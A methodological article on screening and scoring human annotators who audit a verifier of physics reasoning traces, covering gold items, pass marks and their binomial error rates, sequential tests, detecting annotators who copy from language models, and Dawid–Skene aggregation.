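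Scoring needs a written rule too, because annotators often give more than one judgement per trace. Bourigault's annotators marked four components of each trace, but the protocol doesn't specify whether an annotator who gets one of the four wrong fails the whole gold trace. An annotator who marks each component of a sound trace correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score 95% if the auditor scores components separately and about 81% if the auditor requires all four to be correct. The auditor also needs to decide in advance how to score "ambiguous", which is a wrong answer on a clear-cut item but a reasonable response to a badly written one.

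### Silent checks, feedback and attention checks

Annotators usually never learn which traces were hidden gold items or how they scored on them. Some systems instead show annotators their mistakes on these items immediately. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* calls such items "visible gold" and tests them on people drawing boxes around objects in images. The best version improved box accuracy by 7%.

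Giving annotators feedback on known-answer items trains them. This is useful before an audit starts, but during the audit it can change how they judge the remaining traces, so withholding feedback is a safer way to measure their accuracy.

Both differ from the attention checks common in surveys, which ask people to follow an instruction, such as choosing a particular option. Someone who knows no physics can pass an instruction check. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* also suggests instructions in hidden or white text, which a program may obey but a person won't see. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an artificial survey respondent that passed 99.8% of such quality checks over 6,000 trials.

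Bourigault calls the 50 gold traces attention checks, but annotators are supposed to need knowledge of physics to judge them. Whether they do depends on which traces are in the set.

### What fifty sound traces can measure

An annotator's expected score on a set of gold items is

expected score = share sound × specificity + share flawed × sensitivity

All of Bourigault's gold items are sound, so the second term is zero and the score measures specificity alone. The table compares that set with one that is half sound and half flawed, for four invented annotators:

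| Annotator | Specificity | Sensitivity | Score, all sound | Score, half flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Strict | 70% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The lenient annotator misses three flaws in five, yet would on average score 95% on the all-sound set, above Bourigault's pass mark of 80%, and 67.5% on the mixed set. The strict annotator, who catches nearly every flaw, would probably fail the all-sound set. An all-sound test therefore passes careless annotators and tends to remove the most critical ones.

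Showing annotators the reference answer makes the problem worse. Every gold trace ends in the correct answer, so an annotator who marked traces as correct whenever the answers matched would score 100% without reading any reasoning. The same annotator would miss nearly all the invalid traces with correct answers, and the audit is meant to support a claim about those traces. The best test items for this audit are therefore flawed traces with correct answers. Most of Bourigault's planted errors would produce them because, apart from the faithfulness errors, they don't change the answer.

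The published results give some reassurance that the annotators could recognise flaws. Annotators who missed most flaws would have rejected most of the verifier's flags, which would have made its measured precision low. The lenient annotator in the table would confirm only 40% of the flags even if all of them were right. Bourigault reports a precision of 0.84 over all audited labels, so the annotators must have recognised most of the flaws the verifier found.

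This doesn't show how well the annotators caught errors the verifier missed. Perhaps the verifier caught the obvious errors, and both it and the annotators missed the subtle ones. In that case its measured precision is accurate, but its measured recall of 0.78 is too high because the calculation leaves out the errors that both missed. Gold items with subtle errors would have tested this directly.

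### A worker who approved nearly every website

Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to collect labels for a classifier of adult websites. The workers sorted websites into four classes: general audience, parental guidance, restricted and pornographic. Ipeirotis reports in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* that one worker labelled 99.9% of the general-audience sites correctly but also labelled 99.2% of the pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience. This worker would have scored almost perfectly on a one-sided gold set made up of general-audience sites.

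Ipeirotis found the worker without gold items, by comparing their labels with those of nine others. The method starts by treating the majority label for each site as correct. It estimates each worker's error rates from these labels, then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to better workers. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. With only two annotators, as in Bourigault's audit, there is no majority to start from.

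A gold set that includes flawed items can still make a spammer look more accurate than an honest worker if those items are as rare as they are in the population. In Ipeirotis's illustration, 85% of sites are suitable for everyone and 15% are pornographic. A spammer who approves everything is wrong 15% of the time, while an honest worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time.

His solution is to score workers by how much their labels reveal. The calculation works out, for each label a worker gives, how likely each true class is. It then finds the average cost of the remaining uncertainty and compares it with the cost for a worker whose labels carry no information:

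quality = 1 − (expected cost for the worker / expected cost for a spammer)

With the 85/15 split and both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the honest worker's quality is 0.22 and the spammer's is 0. In an audit with only two labels, the simpler measure sensitivity + specificity − 1 works nearly as well. It is 0 for anyone who gives the same answer to every trace, 0.35 for the lenient annotator and 0.60 for the balanced one. It is also the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

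Accuracy scores can also make a good annotator look bad. The chief executive of AdSafe, the company behind the project, labelled 80% of general-audience sites as needing parental guidance, and every parental-guidance site as restricted. If 85% of sites are general-audience and each of the other classes makes up 5%, Ipeirotis calculates an error rate of 73%. But the mistakes were so consistent that a program could correct most of them, because every site the executive labelled "parental guidance" was actually a general-audience site. An annotator in a trace audit might similarly file every unit error under "state". The auditor could detect this habit using gold items with planted errors, by checking which labels the annotator chose as well as the total score.

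In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), annotators took a qualification test in which they had to mark the parts of a text that contain errors. To pass, they needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own reference annotations. Most text is free of errors, so someone who marked nothing would have high accuracy but an F1 of zero. The researchers invited 50 of the 230 people who took the test to the main task, and 45 accepted.

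### Gold items that stand out, are too easy or have the wrong label

Gold items work only if annotators treat them like any other trace. Annotators may recognize Bourigault's gold traces because they were made from templates, which tend to produce the same sentences with different numbers, whereas seven language models would phrase things in many different ways. The 50 gold traces are spread over 17 scenario families, so each family has about three. By the third inclined plane with identical wording, an annotator could guess which traces were constructed, and that constructed traces were always sound.

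Gold items are better made from traces that the audited models wrote. The auditor has experts confirm that the traces are sound, then plants errors in some of them. If only templates are available, a person or a model can reword them, and an expert can then check that the rewording hasn't introduced a mistake. The auditor can test whether the gold items blend in by asking a colleague to pick them out of a mixed batch. If one trace in eight is gold, a colleague who can't tell the difference should be right in about 12.5% of picks.

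Gold items also tend to be easier than the rest, because auditors want items whose labels nobody disputes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling interview quotations with help from language models, took its four test questions from quotations on which earlier annotators had very high agreement. Such questions can confirm that someone understands the categories, but they reveal little about how that person handles unclear cases, where annotators are most likely to differ.

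Planted errors may be too easy to spot for a similar reason. Bourigault trained a small Qwen model to prefer sound traces over flawed ones. It chose the sound trace 79% of the time when the flawed one had a planted error of a type it hadn't trained on, but only 71% when the error was one a model had made naturally. People may not show the same gap, but an annotator's sensitivity to planted errors is best read as an upper estimate of their sensitivity to real ones.

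The known-answer items should include real flaws, particularly ones that one expert missed at first but accepted once another pointed them out. These flaws have an agreed label but are not obvious. The auditor should report results for easy and hard items separately, because a combined score depends on the proportion of each.

Some gold labels will be wrong. One of Bourigault's planted relation errors changes "on" to "above", but a block on a table is also above it, so the altered trace may contain no physical error. Another edit brings in a physical rule from a different scenario family, but a rule from free fall can still be valid for a projectile. Items labeled sound can also be mislabeled, because the recomputation check confirms that the numbers lead to the right answer, not that every sentence describes the scene correctly.

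If a share w of the gold labels is wrong, and annotators choose between two labels, a person with true accuracy a will have an expected score of

measured accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × w

With one gold label in ten wrong, an annotator who is right 90% of the time would score 82% on average, barely above Bourigault's pass mark. If every gold trace is labeled sound, an attentive annotator who finds a real flaw in one loses a point, while someone who approves everything loses none.

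Before using a gold item, the auditor should have a second expert label it without seeing the intended answer. Any item that both annotators later get wrong in the same way is worth rechecking. Rechecking only failed items can raise scores but not lower them, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the passed items.

### Gold items that annotators recognise or share

A gold set is usually small, and on a large platform each gold item reaches many more workers than an ordinary question does. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who pool information about the questions they have seen can infer which ones are probably gold.

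Checco and colleagues ran simulations using records from two real labelling jobs. Workers who concentrated on the suspected gold questions could finish in about a fifth of the time in some versions of the smaller job, and in about half the time in the larger one. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark throughout, so the checks would not have detected the problem. The simulation assumed that every worker took part, and they expect only a negligible time saving if one in ten does. In an experiment with real people, workers spent more time on the questions that the system pointed out but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

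The obvious defence is to use a larger gold set and show each item as rarely as possible. In Checco and colleagues' mathematical model, raising the share of gold questions above 16% kept the chance of recognising one below 20% when a quarter of the work was done and workers completed about 30 questions each. But workers then spend more of their paid time on questions that add nothing to the data.

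An audit in which two annotators both read all 400 traces is much less exposed, because each trace appears exactly twice whether or not it is gold. The annotators could still compare notes, so the auditor should ask them not to discuss individual traces until both have finished. A bigger problem is that Bourigault has released the 200 reference traces. A new audit needs new gold items, because the auditor has to assume that annotators, and the language models they might consult, can find the answers to the released ones.

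### Annotators who ask a language model

An annotator can paste a trace into a language model and copy its verdict. If the model is good at physics, the annotator will pass the known-answer checks, perhaps with a better score than someone who reads the traces carefully, even though the audit is then comparing one model with another.

This matters particularly when the verifier is also a language model, because models may make the same mistakes. Ren and colleagues' experts agreed with their panel on about 75% of solutions. Suppose an annotator with the same true agreement had taken 30% of their labels from a model that always gave the panel's verdict. The observed agreement would have been

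0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.83

The verifier would have looked much better than it was. Two annotators who consulted the same model would also have agreed more often, so their high kappa would not have revealed the problem.

Estimates of how many annotators do this vary widely, and most come from writing tasks or surveys. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise texts. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that figure by about half. The model-assisted summaries were of high quality, so an ordinary quality check would not have removed them.

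More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share could well be higher, since researchers can only report what they detect, and those with more than five years' experience reported it more often than those with one or two. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, admitted using a language model for open-ended questions.

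Thirty-one of the 44 researchers had taken precautions, and 19 of those had used attention checks. Workers can therefore use language models even in studies that include attention checks. The checks may still help, because researchers whose precautions worked would not be among the 44.

Fully automated respondents seem to be much rarer than people who get help. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a comparison that found little evidence of AI agents on most survey platforms. Mechanical Turk was the exception, with signs of automation in 16% of responses, though the researchers suspect old-fashioned scripts more than chatbots. In the same study, Prolific's authenticity checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific.

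A tool that detects automated respondents may not catch an annotator who reads a model's verdict in another window and clicks "incorrect" by hand. Judging traces requires mostly clicks, so there is little text to check for a machine's style. Skilled and closely managed workers sometimes use AI too. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

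For an audit with a handful of annotators, supervision is the most direct remedy. The annotators can work together in one room, or on a computer without access to other programs, and the auditor can pay them by the hour so that they gain nothing by rushing. Asking for a short reason with each "incorrect" mark also helps, because the auditor can later question the annotator about a few of those reasons.

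Gold items can help detect annotators who copy from a language model if the auditor chooses traces that models misjudge but experts don't. The auditor can find these by running several models on expert-labelled traces and keeping the ones the models get wrong. An annotator who misses these items but does well on everything else may be copying. A low score on them justifies a conversation with the annotator but doesn't prove copying, since people can also misjudge traces that models get wrong. The items go out of date as models improve, so the auditor has to test them again shortly before the audit.

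*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses no known-answer items. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that reward truthful answers by comparing people's reports with each other. Simple agreement would be a bad measure because people who copied from the same model would agree almost perfectly. Any such method has to discount the agreement that a shared model would produce, which is difficult with only two annotators.

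### If gold items stay in the published sample

Gold items are only for scoring the annotators, and the auditor should exclude them from the sample used to measure the verifier. The auditor chose them for their known labels, so they have no inclusion probability and do not represent any part of the population.

Bourigault reports the verifier's scores with n = 400, the size of the full sample before any exclusions, so it is unclear whether the gold traces stayed in. If the gold traces did remain in the analysis, their effect would depend on the measure. Suppose the other 350 traces include 150 flawed ones, and the verifier has roughly the published precision and recall on them. It passes all 50 gold traces, and the annotators also mark them as correct:

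| Measure | 350 audited traces | With 50 gold traces added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84% | 84% |
| Recall | 78% | 78% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Specificity | 89% | 91% |
| Miss rate among unflagged traces | 16% | 13% |
| Prevalence | 43% | 38% |
| Kappa, verifier and annotators | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The published precision, recall and F1 would stay the same, because none of them counts sound traces that the verifier passed. But any gold traces that the verifier wrongly flagged would lower its precision. Prevalence and the miss rate would be too low, and kappa slightly too high.

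The abstention rate would also change. The verifier abstained on none of the released reference traces. If the published rate of 7.2% covers all 400 traces, including 50 of these, the rate on the other 350 was about 8.2%. Without 50 easy agreements, the two annotators' published kappa of 0.72 could fall to about 0.69, still above the protocol's minimum of 0.65.

Known-answer items can stay in the audit sample only if the auditor draws the sample at random and then asks experts to label part of it. The expert-labeled traces keep their usual weights, and the auditor can use their labels both to score the annotators and to measure the verifier.

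### How many to use

Every known-answer item takes time that an annotator could have spent on a trace with an unknown label. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) calculated the best balance between the two kinds of item for a related problem, in which workers estimate numbers, such as prices, and may be biased, erratic or both. The researchers use the known-answer items to estimate each worker's faults, correct or weight the worker's other answers accordingly, and combine the results.

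If each worker answers L items, of which k have known answers, the average squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to

(1 + a/k) / (L − k)

As k rises, the numerator falls because the researchers learn more about each worker, and the denominator falls because fewer answers remain for the items of interest. The best k is roughly √(a × L), where a is 1 if workers differ only in bias, 2 if they differ only in how erratic they are, and 3 if they differ in both. For L = 400 items per worker, the exact formula gives 19, 26 or 32 known-answer items, respectively.

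Using somewhat more gold items than the best number adds little error. With 50, the error would be between 2% and 6% higher. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also tested the formula on estimates made by real people. It worked well for 386 people predicting the results of American football games. For 155 students guessing the prices of household goods, the best number was higher than the formula predicted, but following the formula reduced accuracy only slightly.

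Fewer known-answer items are enough if researchers also judge workers by how well they agree with each other on the remaining items. The best number of known-answer items per worker is then about the number of questions each worker answers divided by the square root of the number of items with unknown answers. With 10,000 such items and as many workers, each answering 400 questions, this comes to four. But the method relies on a correct statistical model of how workers err. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler deliberately used a model that ignored bias, the best number rose to almost half of each worker's questions.

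The square-root rule applies when workers give numerical estimates and the known-answer items are used to correct or weight each worker's contribution. Bourigault's annotators chose between categories, and the known-answer items were used only to decide whether to keep or discard their labels. That decision requires enough items to separate acceptable annotators from unacceptable ones, and the number needed depends on the auditor's pass mark.

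## Setting the accuracy an annotator must reach

A pass mark is the score an annotator must reach on the known-answer items for their labels to be kept. The score is only an estimate of the annotator's accuracy, because chance can raise or lower it. Bourigault required at least 40 correct answers out of 50. An annotator whose true accuracy on such items is 80% has a 58% chance of passing.

### How often annotators of different ability pass

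If the items are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. For an annotator with true accuracy a, the chance of getting at least c of n items right is

P(pass) = Σ [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over k from c to n. With the pass mark fixed at 80%, the result depends heavily on the length of the test:

| True accuracy | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
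|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 24% | 8% |
| 75% | 53% | 41% | 26% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 85% | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

A fifty-item test works very well for telling a 70% accurate annotator from a 90% accurate one, but it separates 75% from 85% only roughly. With a ten-item test, more than a third of annotators who are 70% accurate would pass.

A borderline score on a short test also leaves an annotator's true accuracy uncertain. By Wilson's method, a score of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of 67% to 89%, 16 out of 20 with 58% to 92%, and 8 out of 10 with 49% to 94%. The last range includes 50%, so someone who just passes a ten-item test on telling sound traces from flawed ones could be guessing.

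These figures overstate the test's precision if the items resemble each other. Bourigault's gold set has about three traces per scenario family. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the test is about as precise as one with 32 independent items.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens to a hundred known-answer questions to monitor annotators. It also warns against questions with uncertain answers, because a careful annotator and one who answers at random can then get similar scores.

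### Choosing a pass mark from the harm each error does

To choose a mark, the auditor first decides which accuracy would be unacceptable and which would be good. Suppose these are 70% and 90%. With 50 items, each possible mark gives a different balance between two errors:

| Pass mark | Chance of admitting a 70% annotator | Chance of losing a 90% annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 39 | 14% | 0.3% |
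| 40 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 41 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 42 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 43 | 0.7% | 12% |

The auditor then weighs the errors by how much harm they do and how often each kind of annotator applies:

expected harm = q × H₁ × P(poor annotator passes) + (1 − q) × H₂ × P(good annotator fails)

Here q is the share of candidates who are poor annotators, H₁ is the harm of admitting one of them, and H₂ is the harm of losing a good one. If one candidate in five is poor and both errors are equally harmful, the best mark is 40. If admitting a poor annotator is ten times as harmful as losing a good one, the best mark rises to 42. If losing a good annotator is ten times as harmful, marks of 38 and 39 are about equally good.

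A poor annotator can badly distort an audit's results. Suppose 84% of a verifier's flags are right. An annotator who is 90% accurate on both sound and flawed traces would confirm 77% of the flags, and one who is 70% accurate on both would confirm 64%. The harm of losing a good annotator depends on how easily the auditor can replace them. A crowdsourcing platform can give the work to someone else within hours, so it can set a strict threshold, but an audit with two annotators loses half its labels if it excludes one.

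Factories have long used the same arithmetic in acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. The buyer fixes both risks in advance and finds the smallest sample that meets them. If an auditor sets both at 5%, distinguishing annotators who are 70% accurate from those who are 90% accurate requires 41 items, with at least 34 correct answers to pass. Distinguishing 80% from 90% requires about 135 items.

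Auditors can also apply acceptance sampling to the annotators' real work instead of to planted items. *DuReader* (2017), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, used about 800 workers and 52 experts. It divided the data into 20 groups according to who had annotated it, and other experts rechecked 5% of each group. If a group's accuracy was below 95%, the people responsible revised their answers and the check began again. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which has people correct machine-written reasoning steps, audits 10% of the work and requires the share of unsatisfactory items to stay below 30%, a loose limit for labels meant to serve as the standard of correctness.

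Rechecking real work avoids the problem of annotators recognising gold items, and it covers the hard cases. But a second expert has to read every sampled trace, and the result depends on that expert being right.

### Tests that stop early

Some annotators are so clearly good or bad that a full test wastes time. The simplest shortcut is to stop the test once the result is certain. On Bourigault's test, an annotator with 11 wrong answers can no longer reach 40.

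Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, usually stops much sooner. After each item, the auditor updates a running total that measures how much better the answers fit a 90% annotator than a 70% one:

- A correct answer adds ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25.
- A wrong answer subtracts ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10.
- The annotator passes if the total reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. These limits, ln 19 and −ln 19, keep both risks near 5%.

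An annotator passes if the first twelve answers are all correct and fails if the first three are all wrong. On average, an annotator with 70% or 90% accuracy needs about 20 to 25 items, compared with 41 in the fixed test. Annotators with accuracy between those levels need more, so the auditor should set a maximum number of items.

A sequential test works best before the audit begins. Hidden items also detect fatigue, so they have to continue until the last session even if an annotator has already shown they are competent.

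Checking an ordinary pass mark repeatedly removes many good annotators. An auditor who applies the 80% mark after the first ten items loses 7% of annotators with 90% accuracy, compared with 1% on the full 50-item test. The same problem arises if the auditor gives 20 new items in each of ten rounds and drops anyone who scores below 15 in any round. An annotator with a steady accuracy of 85% has a 93% chance of passing each round but only a 50% chance of passing all ten.

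### Separate pass marks for sound and flawed items

An annotator's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on either flawed or sound items. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested eight language models as verifiers on 237 physics solutions. One of them, deepseek-v4flash, flagged 94.5% of the solutions. It caught 97.2% of the flawed ones (sensitivity) but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones (specificity). An annotator with the same rates would score 88% on a gold set in which 90% of the items were flawed.

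An equal mix of sound and flawed items reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 25 items of each kind and a pass mark of 40 out of 50, an annotator who is always right about sound traces but misses 40% of flaws passes 59% of the time. Requiring at least 20 out of 25 on each kind lowers that chance to 3%.

Requiring two passes also excludes some good annotators. Someone who is 90% accurate on both kinds of item passes the single test 99% of the time and the double test 93% of the time. Lowering each pass mark to 19 raises the good annotator's pass rate on the double test to 98%, while the one-sided annotator passes 7% of the time.

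The pass marks for sensitivity and specificity don't have to be equal. In the invented population from earlier sections, only 2% of the 9,500 unflagged traces are flawed. An annotator with 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity would call 6.7% of them flawed, mostly by mistake. The verifier's estimated recall would then drop from the true 68% to 36%, even though this annotator would pass a test with an 80% mark. If nearly all the traces are sound, the auditor needs a specificity mark well above 80%, or a second reader for every unflagged trace that the first one rejects.

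### How reasoning datasets screened their labellers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers judge individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. They gave candidates 30 screening questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. In each later round of labelling, the labellers also received 10 to 20 known-answer problems, which tested whether they caught incorrect steps. The researchers used the results to remove or retrain labellers.

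The resulting dataset, *PRM800K*, contains 800,000 step labels. Its files include an anonymous code for each labeller and show whether a solution was a screening or quality-control question. Other researchers can therefore study how labellers' scores relate to the rest of their work, which few datasets allow.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and required them to pass a proficiency exam, but did not publish the pass mark. Even these experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, with up to two more if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logical and scientific reasoning, also required a competency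 test and used three annotators per item, and discarded about 15% of items.

Discarding items protects a benchmark from doubtful labels, but it would bias an audit. The first three experts agreed on 48% of the flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept from their hardest source, compared with 80% of the sound ones. The rule therefore probably removed flawed solutions more often than sound ones, and an auditor who followed it would underestimate how common flaws are.

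Several recent projects publish a pass mark. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with multiple images, asked graduate students and other experts to verify model-written solutions. These annotators first had to match an expert's labels on at least 80% of 30 test items. *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutors for harm to students, used ten-item tests with a pass mark of eight. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 candidates on sorting sentences from harmful reasoning traces into 16 categories and admitted the eight who scored above 60%.

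The nominal marks of 75% and 80% describe tests of very different strictness. These are the chances of passing if each item counts once and the items are independent:

| Source | Correct answers required | Chance for a 70% annotator | Chance for a 90% annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | 23 of 30 | 28% | 99% |
| *SafeTutors* | 8 of 10 | 38% | 93% |
| *OMIBench* | 24 of 30 | 16% | 97% |
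| Bourigault | 40 of 50 | 8% | 99% |

The eight-out-of-ten test admits more 70% annotators than the test with the nominally lower mark of 75%, simply because it is shorter.

The difficulty of the task matters as well. A guesser would get about 6% of Kakkar and colleagues' items right if the 16 categories were equally likely, but about 50% on a choice between sound and flawed, so a score of 60% on their test is more demanding than it looks beside 80%. Their test also concentrated on categories that are easy to confuse. The annotators they admitted later agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other.

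None of these projects explains its choice of threshold, though convention probably plays a part. Checco and colleagues described 70% as the default on Figure Eight, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) used the same threshold when the platform was still called CrowdFlower. By the calculation above, Bourigault's 40 out of 50 is a sensible threshold for separating annotators who are 70% accurate from those who are 90% accurate, if both errors are equally harmful and one candidate in five is poor. But the protocol doesn't include that reasoning, and with only sound gold items, the threshold measures only specificity.

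Other projects rely more on training and second readers. Pandit and colleagues refined their instructions over several pilot rounds, spot-checked labels as they arrived, and put every annotation through three further rounds of review. For *GRACE* (2026), two pairs of trained annotators labelled reasoning steps independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. For *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the researchers annotated the traces themselves and repeated their trial rounds until they largely agreed. Using researchers as annotators ensures expertise, but people who train together until they agree may come to share the same mistakes.

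### Who fails, and why

Failure rates vary widely. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) gave crowd workers a qualification test. Of the 346 people who took it, 145 passed and went on to annotate at least one abstract. The researchers later blocked only one of those 145 for repeatedly failing hidden gold items. This suggests that a test beforehand removes most of the unsuitable workers, although lenient hidden checks would produce the same pattern. In *SafeTutors*, 24 of 33 crowd workers passed, as did everyone with a doctorate. One physics undergraduate failed, and the researchers replaced them.

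Annotators may fall short of the required accuracy because they are careless, because they lack the expertise, or because they know the physics but struggle with the language of the traces. Researchers sometimes screen for language directly. For example, *LLMs as Span Annotators* recruited only people whose first language was English.

An annotator who disagrees with a gold label may be right. *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews* (2018) had crowd workers decide whether 374 scientific papers met certain criteria. For nearly half of the papers that the crowd seemed to classify wrongly, either the researchers' gold label was wrong or the researchers were unsure after reading the abstract closely. A strict pass mark would have penalized workers for some of these answers.

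Guidelines can also allow more than one reasonable reading. Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently labelled 18 physics traces. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. The researchers settled on a rule that a false statement made along the way counts as an error, but abandoning the approach does not. Before that rule, an annotator could have failed a gold item just by interpreting the guidelines differently.

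The pilot also shows that the pass mark annotators can reach depends on the question. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. An 80% pass mark on the second question would probably have excluded almost everybody. Yeadon and colleagues changed the task instead of setting a pass mark. They dropped the coherence rating, because 92% of the judgements were the same, and the choice of error type, because annotators mostly used only two categories.

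### What exclusion does to an audit's results

If one of only two annotators fails, double labelling ends, and the auditor can no longer measure agreement between annotators or use their disagreements to find ambiguous traces. This is quite likely even with competent people. If both of Bourigault's annotators had a true accuracy of 85%, there was a 23% chance that at least one would fail. At 80%, the chance was 66%. The protocol does not provide for replacing an annotator who fails. Bourigault doesn't publish the annotators' scores, but the reported kappa implies that both sets of labels were kept.

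An auditor can reduce this risk by testing three or four candidates before the audit and choosing two who pass. The auditor then needs the hidden items mainly to detect a later decline in accuracy.

Direct evidence on how exclusions change the results of trace audits is scarce, but a calculation shows that they can make an estimate worse. Take the lenient, balanced and strict annotators from the previous section, and a verifier whose true precision is 84%:

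| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 95% | 34% |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Strict | 95% | 70% | 85% |

On average, the three annotators confirm 63% of the flags. A test with only sound items will probably remove the strict annotator. If the other two stay, the average falls to 52%, which is further from the true rate.

The timing of the decision matters too, because an auditor who has seen the labels may notice that the verifier looks better without one annotator, and then find good reasons for a mark that this annotator misses. Suppose two annotators' labels each give the verifier an F1 that varies randomly around the same true value, with a standard deviation of four points. Keeping the annotator who gives the higher F1 raises the published F1 by 2.3 points on average. Bourigault's unit/scale label missed the limit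 for primary evidence by two points.

The auditor should write down the pass mark, the scoring rule and the plan for replacements before anyone reads a trace. If a gold item later turns out to be wrong, the auditor can correct it and rescore every annotator, ideally without looking at the effect on the verifier's results.

### Retraining annotators

Annotators who fail at first can often learn. For *VQA Therapy* (2023), 20 crowd workers marked the regions of images that supported different answers to a question. The researchers reviewed ten random tasks from each worker and gave feedback. Twelve workers passed the first review without any problems, 18 passed the second, and all 20 passed the third. Excluding workers after the first review would have removed eight who later passed.

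Repeated tests also give poor annotators more chances to pass by luck. Someone with 75% accuracy who learns nothing between attempts has a 26% chance of passing Bourigault's test on a single attempt, but a 60% chance of passing at least one of three versions. The auditor should use new items each time and either raise the pass mark for later attempts or keep checking the annotator's work. *VQA Therapy* continued to monitor the eight workers who had needed more than one review.

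Retraining belongs before the audit. If an annotator's standards change halfway through, the auditor has to discard or redo the earlier labels.

### Weighting annotators by their error rates

Jin and colleagues describe aggregation as the main alternative to filtering workers. It keeps everyone's labels and tries to limit the influence of the wrong ones. The classic method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. Like the method Ipeirotis used on the website labels, it alternates between estimating each annotator's error rates and recalculating the labels. For sound and flawed traces, the steps are:

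1. For each trace i, set a starting probability Tᵢ that it is flawed, equal to the share of annotators who marked it flawed.
2. Estimate prevalence as the average of Tᵢ over all traces.
3. Estimate each annotator's sensitivity as the sum of Tᵢ over the traces they marked flawed, divided by the sum of Tᵢ over all the traces they read. Estimate specificity in the same way, using 1 − Tᵢ and the traces they marked sound.
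4. Recalculate the odds that each trace is flawed. Start from prevalence / (1 − prevalence). For each annotator who marked the trace flawed, multiply by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For each who marked it sound, multiply by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.
5. Convert the odds back into probabilities, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 40% of traces are flawed. An annotator who is 90% accurate on both kinds marks a trace flawed, and two annotators who are 60% accurate on both mark it sound. The odds are

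(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67

so the trace is flawed with a probability of 73%, although a majority vote would call it sound.

The method can also use labels that a pass mark would exclude. The lenient annotator overlooks many flaws, but the ones they report are usually real. When they mark a trace flawed, the odds that it is flawed rise by a factor of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, whereas marking it sound lowers those odds only to 63% of what they were.

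Two annotators are too few for this method. Their labels on a set of traces give three independent proportions, but the method has to estimate five numbers (prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities). Three annotators give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. An auditor could use the verifier as the third labeller, but its errors may overlap with the annotators', and its own labels would help determine how it is judged.

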